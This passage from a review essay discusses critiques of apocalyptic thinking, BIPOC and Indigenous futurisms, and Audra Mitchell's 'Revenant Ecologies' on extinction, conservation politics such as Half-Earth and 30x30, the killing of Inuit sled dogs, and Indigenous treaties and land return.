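Mitchell and Chaudhury propose learning instead from BIPOC futurisms, visions of the future by Black, Indigenous and other people of colour in fiction, art and theory. They look there for "more just and vibrant futures", in the plural. "Worlding" in their title refers to making worlds.

Two novels illustrate what Indigenous futurisms can offer. In Cherie Dimaline's *The Marrow Thieves*, climate change and disease have killed half the population, and most survivors can no longer dream and are going mad. Indigenous people can still dream, so "recruiters" hunt them for their bone marrow and hold them in a new version of the residential schools. In *Killer of Enemies*, which *Beyond the End* discusses, a heroine named after the nineteenth-century Apache warrior and prophet Lozen kills monsters for vicious rulers and feigns loyalty while she plans her family's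 escape.

Unlike the foragers in Hanson's refuge, the characters in these books have purposes of their own, and they draw on a history in which their people survived earlier attempts to destroy them. Such fiction can change what readers regard as a good recovery, because its survivors have little reason to want the old order back, though it cannot help a government estimate how likely a pandemic is.

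Stories like these are apocalyptic too, which raises the question of how far the critique of apocalypse should go. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, argues that it depends on who is imagining the end. Normal politics offers oppressed groups little hope of real change, so a vision of the whole order collapsing can explain their situation and reveal possibilities. Davidson's examples include Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831 and W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet", in which a Black man in a devastated New York can eat in a hotel that had kept him out. Powerful groups already have choices, and apocalyptic talk hides them, as when colonisers in the Americas made dispossession look like a necessity.

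Davidson lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among the critics of apocalyptic politics, but he agrees with them that white environmentalists in the global North claim to speak for humanity while expressing the fears of the well-off. His defence of apocalypse "from below" therefore amends their argument more than it refutes it. It would contradict them only if they rejected every vision of the end, and their interest in BIPOC futurisms suggests that they do not.

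He is less convincing when he says that even a nuclear war that extinguished humanity would be the end of "a particular world". People imagine such a war from particular positions, but it would kill all of them. Davidson also discusses the political theorist Alison McQueen, who defends images of catastrophe as a way to overcome the biases that lead people to underestimate global risks. Her argument is a reason to keep some warnings from above, provided those who issue them also say who caused the danger and what choices remain.

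Chipato and Chandler criticise from the opposite direction. They accept that for many peoples the apocalypse came long ago, with slavery and colonial conquest, but they object to what they call "affirmative" thought, which looks for alternative futures in the ways that oppressed peoples have survived. They argue that those ways of living formed under violence that continues today, and that praising them as resilient or creative can make the violence look like a permanent condition to which people should adapt. Such praise also casts the oppressed as saviours of everyone else. Chipato and Chandler instead propose a "Black Horizon". They consider the present world anti-Black at its foundations, and argue that scholars should work to take it apart before they imagine a better one.

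They mention Mitchell and Chaudhury only in a note, as one example of a larger body of work, so the criticism may not fit the article closely. Mitchell and Chaudhury do start from present injustice, and half of their article is about how powerful people imagine the future. The warning about saviours is still useful. Readers who turn to Indigenous novels mainly for tips on surviving climate change are again using Indigenous people as a resource, which is what Mitchell and Chaudhury accuse Hanson of doing.

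The advice to dismantle first and imagine later is much weaker. People who want to abolish an institution usually have to say what will replace it, which requires some picture of the future. The advice is also hard to reconcile with Chandler's earlier reply to *Planet Politics*, which recommended learning from communities that already live well with other species.

### Reception in work on existential risk

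Activists as well as academics have read the article. The Tishman Center's *Is The World Ending?*, a collection of queer perspectives from the global South published in 2025 or later, lists it as a key source and encourages readers to embrace "plural futures".

Other writers have made related criticisms of fears about AI. Syed Mustafa Ali, in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, connects apocalyptic ideas about AI with anxiety over the decline of white dominance. Davidson criticizes Silicon Valley billionaires who say that the only way to survive disasters such as nuclear war or misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) is to escape to bunkers or space colonies. He objects that this makes a choice about how to spend a fortune look like a necessity. His objection applies to the escape plans, not to the claim that such AI would be dangerous. People who have no means of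 escape have the most to gain from making AI safe.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss Mitchell and Chaudhury in one sentence of their review, together with the philosopher Torres. They write that critics contend that focusing on the extinction of humanity as a whole, or on hypothetical future lives, ignores or may draw attention away from catastrophes that existing peoples, particularly marginalised and Indigenous ones, are living through. They also raise the related issue of responsibility, since a few countries, mostly in the global North, build nuclear weapons and advanced AI, while people everywhere bear the risk. They do not try to settle these debates.

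This summary leaves out both "white futures" and BIPOC futurisms, which reduces the critique to a claim about attention. That claim is easier to satisfy, and easier for extinction researchers to accept, than the full critique. A foundation could satisfy it by funding work on present catastrophes as well as future ones, while still leaving the same few people to decide which future is worth protecting.

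## Revenant Ecologies, conservation and Indigenous resurgence

Conservationists also have to decide which future to protect, because their money is limited and people usually live on the land they want. Mitchell's *Revenant Ecologies* (2023) is about the harm they can do in the process. According to the publisher's description in NHBS's *Revenant Ecologies*, Mitchell argues that current conservation magnifies forms of "structural violence" such as colonialism, racism and ableism (discrimination against disabled people). Structural violence is a term from peace research for harm that institutions cause without anyone having to attack another person. The concept lets Mitchell treat extinction as something people do, even when nobody meant to wipe out a species.

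### (Bio)plurality and the violence of extinction

Mitchell first questions the picture of extinction as "megadeath", a word Cold War strategists used for a million deaths. According to Vera Fibisan's (2024) review in *Green Letters*, Mitchell objects that this picture treats extinction as something that passively happens to beings rather than something done to them. For example, a graph can accurately show animal numbers falling without showing who cleared the forest.

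O'Key makes a similar complaint about "human activities", the usual phrase for the cause of the present extinctions, because it covers both subsistence hunters and oil companies. He also criticises the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert for tracing the problem to the emergence of the human species, perhaps 200,000 years ago, because that attributes extinction to human nature rather than to particular ways of life.

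Colonialism and capitalism can't explain every extinction people have caused, though. Polynesian settlers wiped out the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, centuries before Europeans arrived. Mitchell's account is more convincing for recent centuries, when empires and global markets spread the same kinds of destruction across most of the world.

Mitchell proposes the concept of (bio)plurality in place of biodiversity. It refers to the irreplaceable relations and differences that let plural life forms thrive together. Biodiversity also means more than a list of species, since the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity defines it as variability within species, between species and of ecosystems. But people can measure variability and therefore trade it. A developer who drains one wetland may pay to protect another with similar species and report no net loss. The pricing schemes that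 Theriault and Mitchell criticise treat ecosystems as "banks" or "insurance policies", and include financial products that make money from bets on whether life forms survive. (Bio)plurality rules out such exchanges, because the relations among the beings of one wetland exist nowhere else.

Mitchell calls attacks on these relations "Earth/body violence". Fibisan links the term to Mitchell's idea of "cohabitation", the ties that beings form by living in a shared place. The oil pits in Ecuador illustrate this, since the same waste poisoned the ground, the animals and the people. The conservation scholar Rosaleen Duffy (2024), in a book review for *Environment and Security*, draws attention to a related idea, "environmental ableism". This is a way of thinking that directs pollution towards people whose bodies others already regard as damaged or impure, and whose disappearance they may even want.

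Fibisan would have liked a deeper account of the body, and her example of a gorilla called Mok shows why it matters. London Zoo obtained Mok through a French colonial administrator, after hunters had probably shot his mother to take him. He became famous for eating with cutlery and died in 1938, aged seven, of a kidney disease linked to his diet. His capture broke his relations with other gorillas and with the forest, but he was also sick, and his suffering would have been bad whatever his relations were.

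Panse (2022) argues in *There are no Extinctions in Relations without Bodies* that theories which put relations before bodies cannot account for violence, because only a body can be violated. Panse is criticizing other theorists, mainly Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti, rather than Mitchell, whose name for the harm at least includes the body. Still, (bio)plurality better explains why it is wrong to break up a community of gorillas than why it is wrong to hurt one gorilla.

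The book then turns to invasion. Biologists call an introduced species invasive if it spreads and does damage. Mitchell applies the word to colonising states, which carried many of these species around the world and took over land themselves. This corrects accounts that blame introduced species such as rats but leave out the colonisers who transported them. The species still do damage, though, and changing who governs the land will not stop the introduced fungus that kills whitebark pines.

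Not all introduced species are invasive. In *On the edges of extinction*, Åman (2024) discusses the botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer's example of common plantain, which colonists brought to the Americas. The plant has many medicinal uses and little effect on native ecosystems, and Åman treats it as a model for how settlers might live on other people's land.

### Sled dogs, buffalo and "eliminative violence"

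Between the 1950s and the 1970s, while the Canadian government was moving Inuit into permanent settlements, police and other officials shot large numbers of their sled dogs, or *qimmit*. Officials usually cited rules against loose dogs and the danger of attacks and disease. A police review in 2006 found no organised plan, but many Inuit believe the authorities wanted to keep them from leaving the settlements. The federal government apologised to Inuit of the Qikiqtani region in 2019 and to those of Nunavik in 2024.

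Without a dog team, a family could not easily reach its hunting grounds, and parents had fewer chances to teach children how to handle dogs or travel over sea ice. According to Duffy, Mitchell argues that killing the dogs also destroyed the kinship ties between qimmit and Inuit, and Inuit ways of living with the dogs. This loss would not appear in a count of surviving species, because domestic dogs number in the hundreds of millions.

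The law does not describe the killing of Inuit dogs well either. The 1948 Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups of people, and requires an intent to destroy the group. Ecocide has no settled definition in international law, but in 2021 a panel of lawyers proposed that it should cover severe environmental damage, if widespread or long-term. Shooting dogs in a village hardly meets that standard. Mitchell argues that such killings should be judged in the context of local norms, which here include what Inuit and their dogs owe one another.

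"Eliminative violence" is Mitchell's term for violence that removes groups of people and other beings by destroying the relations between them. It differs from ecocide because the surrounding environment may be largely intact, and from extinction because the species may survive.

The concept needs some limit, since relations between people and animals also end for other reasons. Many Inuit, for example, bought snowmobiles, which were faster than dogs and did not need feeding in summer. A useful test is whether people could have kept the relation if they had wanted to. Families whose dogs the police had shot could not, while a family that sold its dogs to buy a snowmobile had at least some choice.

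The destruction of the North American buffalo was more clearly intentional. Hunters reduced them from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand during the nineteenth century. Some US officials welcomed the slaughter because hungry Plains peoples would have to move to reservations. Several hundred thousand buffalo are alive today, but most are in commercial herds raised for meat. The species' recovery from near-extinction has not restored the way of life based on following the herds. Mitchell also discusses Native Hawaiians' relations with sharks (*manō*). Families honour some sharks as ancestral guardians, so a cull can kill one that a family regards as kin even if many sharks remain.

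### Half-Earth and the politics of emergency

In the sixth chapter Mitchell moves from fears of human extinction to the biologist Edward O. Wilson's plan for preventing the extinction of other species. In *Half-Earth* (2016), Wilson proposed setting aside half the planet's surface for nature. He thought this would save most other species and secure the stable environment that humans need to survive.

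Wilson bases his case on ecologists' finding, in many places, that the number of species a habitat can support rises roughly with the fourth root of its area. A habitat that shrinks to a tenth of its size will eventually keep about 56% of its species, since the fourth root of 0.1 is 0.56, and one that shrinks to half its size will keep about 84%. Wilson expected to do better by choosing the richest places. This is a serious argument, and it shows why scattered small parks would not be enough.

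It does not show that half is a natural threshold. By the same rule, protecting 30% would keep about 74% of species, so the step from 30% to 50% adds ten percentage points. More importantly for Mitchell's criticism, the rule is about habitat, which need not be empty of people. Wilson wrote that his plan need not change who owns the land.

Mitchell objects to how the plan treats the people who live in the proposed reserve. Duffy reports that, in Mitchell's reading, Half-Earth portrays Black, Indigenous and other communities of colour as aggressive, backward or indifferent to the environment. According to Fibisan, Mitchell also complains that Wilson mentions their knowledge mainly in connection with myths. Planners who shared this outlook would see residents as a threat to the reserve, and Wilson's assurance about ownership would not help the many communities that have no legal title to their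 land.

An emergency makes this more dangerous. If everyone's survival is at stake and time is short, consultation looks like a delay, and moving a few thousand people looks like a small harm. The people moved are usually those with the least power to refuse. Duffy also mentions the risk of "eco-apartheid", in which governments fence off land but leave the economic causes of destruction alone.

When Uganda made Bwindi forest a national park in 1991, partly to protect mountain gorillas, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived in such forests for generations. Protection worked for the gorillas, whose numbers have since grown, and this makes Mitchell's argument harder to defend. But it does not show that the evictions were necessary, because the Batwa were not the people clearing most of the forest for farms.

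Emergency measures can also rest on poor information. Åman describes how the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 16 to none in June 1977 to ban all hunting of bowhead whales, after its scientists estimated that some stocks had fallen to between 6% and 10% of their 1850 size. The IWC had not heard from the Iñupiat and Yupik whalers of northern Alaska, who depended on the hunt. Nine whaling captains formed their own commission and objected. That December the IWC allowed 18 strikes or 12 landed whales, compared with an estimated 106 whales struck the previous spring. A larger survey, carried out with the whalers, then found more bowheads than the scientists had assumed, as the captains had suspected.

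The ban was wrong in its procedure, but the worry behind it was reasonable. If the first estimate had been correct, a few more years of hunting might have done permanent damage, whereas the commission could reverse a mistaken ban. In 1978 Edwardsen, the first Indigenous whalers' representative to address the commission, asked for a whale sanctuary in Arctic waters and said that the real danger came from the petrochemical industry. In this case, counting the whales better and listening to the whalers supported each other, which is a difficulty for anyone who treats Indigenous knowledge and scientific management as opposed.

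Duffy sees Half-Earth's logic in "30x30", the international target of conserving at least 30% of land and inland waters and 30% of the sea by 2030. Governments adopted the target in December 2022 as part of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. According to a 2024 UN report, 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea were conserved.

The target has better safeguards than Half-Earth's critics might expect. It recognises Indigenous and traditional territories and requires respect for the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities, including their rights over those territories. Places outside official parks also count if their management conserves nature, so a community need not leave its land for the land to qualify. In 2024 the convention's members created a permanent body on the participation of Indigenous peoples and local communities in the convention's work.

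These safeguards are weak where governments are unwilling to apply them. The framework is not legally binding, the target's wording does not require a community's consent, and many states do not recognise the territories concerned. A government that is behind schedule in 2029 will have a reason to count land towards the target before settling claims to it. Mitchell describes this danger, but it is at least as strong a reason to enforce the safeguards as to abandon the target.

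### Treaties with other beings

Mitchell set out a different response in an earlier article on Indigenous resurgence against "the sixth mass extinction". Resurgence is Indigenous peoples' renewal of their own laws, treaties and relations with land and other beings. In the Anishinaabe, Haudenosaunee and Nêhiyaw (Cree) accounts Mitchell draws on, extinction is a sign that somebody has broken an agreement. Stopping it requires repairing the agreement as well as ending the violence that broke it. Mitchell calls these accounts "stories/theories" because, like theories, they explain causes and guide conduct.

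The Anishinaabe treaty with the deer shows what this involves. Askew (2025), in *Re-Learning Reciprocity*, recounts it as the scholar Heidi Kiiwetinepinesiik Stark taught it to law students on Georgian Bay in Ontario. All the deer once left Anishinaabe territory, and the people sent runners to find them. The runners learned that the deer had gone because hunters were wasting their meat and not honouring their bodies. After many days of discussion, the Anishinaabe made four promises:

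- They would kill deer only when they needed to.
- They would not waste the meat.
- They would protect the homelands of the deer and of the species the deer depended on.
- They would share the meat with people in need.

The deer returned, and according to this account the treaty is still in force. Stark's article, *Respect, Responsibility, and Renewal* (2010), opens with a similar story about a woman who married a beaver.

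The treaty limits hunting, protects habitat, and makes a shortage of deer a reason for people to examine their own conduct. A reader can see these effects without believing that deer negotiate. The treaty also binds the people who made it, and the deer can't release them from it. A wildlife agency might write similar rules, but it would probably call them a management plan, which it could change whenever its priorities changed.

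A non-Indigenous student asked whether the treaty also applied to him, and Stark said she believed it did. Askew, a lawyer of English and Scottish descent, builds on this, arguing that Anishinaabe and other Indigenous nations already had obligations to the animals when they agreed to share their land with settlers, so settlers may have taken on those obligations too. Canadian courts have not gone that far. In *Yahey*, which Askew cites, British Columbia's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the province had breached a treaty by allowing so much industrial development that the Blueberry River First Nations could no longer meaningfully hunt, fish and trap. The court was protecting people's rights, but to do so it had to limit the damage to animals and land.

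Treaties also partly answer the question of who can speak for other beings. Askew describes walks with Tony Chegahno, an Anishinaabe Elder who could tell individual owls apart by their calls. She first took this for a personal enthusiasm but later saw it as legal training. Such knowledge doesn't make anyone infallible about what owls need, but it qualifies a person to speak for them better than membership of a distant council does.

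### Revenance and land return

Mitchell calls the wider process "revenance", which Fibisan quotes as "the return of violenced, silenced, and eliminated life forms". Duffy explains it as a homecoming and a reclaiming of possible futures, not a reversal to an earlier time. Ecological restoration usually aims to bring a damaged place closer to a former or healthy condition. Rewilding gives natural processes more room, often by bringing back large animals and reducing human control. Either kind of project could succeed with no Indigenous people present, but revenance could not if they belonged to the relations that violence had broken.

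Returning land is the book's most concrete proposal. ISRF's announcement of an online launch, *Revenant Ecologies* (2024), lists it beside direct action against structural violence and criticism of talk about "human extinction". The National Bison Range in Montana shows how it can work. The US government took the land from the Flathead Reservation in 1908 to make a refuge for buffalo, and Congress returned it to the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes in 2020. The tribes now manage the herd, which stayed on the land. People and buffalo are again living together there under the tribes' authority, although the open plains of 1800 have not been restored.

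This was an easy case because the land was already a federally owned refuge. Returning farms or towns would set the claims of present residents against those of the people their predecessors displaced. Land return also doesn't guarantee conservation, because a nation that controls its land may decide to mine it. Still, forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon is generally much lower inside recognised Indigenous territories than around them, though remoteness accounts for some of the difference. The better argument for return is that the land was taken unjustly, which doesn't depend on how its owners use it.

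### Choosing without a common measure

Duffy calls *Revenant Ecologies* one of the best books on conservation she has read, and praises its hopefulness and its use of Mitchell's experience as an autistic scholar. Fibisan finds it clear and accessible, and her only substantial reservation is that she wanted more on the body. (Bio)plurality is weakest as a guide to setting conservation priorities, and neither reviewer asks how a conservation agency would use it for that.

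Suppose an agency has money to protect only one of two places. One is an uninhabited marsh with a dozen species that live nowhere else. The other is a river with two such species, where a community fishes under its own laws. A count of species favours the marsh. (Bio)plurality implies that both places contain irreplaceable relations, which is true but does not help the agency choose. Nor can the agency use it to judge the two places equal, because that would require the common measure that Mitchell rejects.

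Mitchell could reply that the agency should not make this choice alone. An Anishinaabe story that Askew retells suggests another way to decide. Rabbit has eaten the roses almost to extinction, and the other animals beat him for it. The rose tells them to stop, because the whole community failed to look after the roses. The animals agree to give roses thorns. They reach this decision by hearing from the injured party and sharing the blame, without calculating whether roses are worth more than rabbits.

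This is a sensible way to settle a conflict between neighbours, but it favours places where people can argue their case, so it favours the river over the marsh, where nobody lives. It also disadvantages creatures that almost nobody meets, such as those that feed on dead whales on the deep-sea floor. The philosopher Michelle Bastian uses this example in a debate that O'Key describes. Van Dooren has rightly answered that people can have ethical relations with beings they never meet, but caring about both places does not provide the money for both.

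(Bio)plurality is more useful for ruling out options than for ranking those that remain. It gives the agency good reason not to evict the river community or let a developer destroy the marsh in return for protecting another one. If the money still covers only one place, the agency will need to know how many species each place would lose, how soon, and whether anyone else could protect them.
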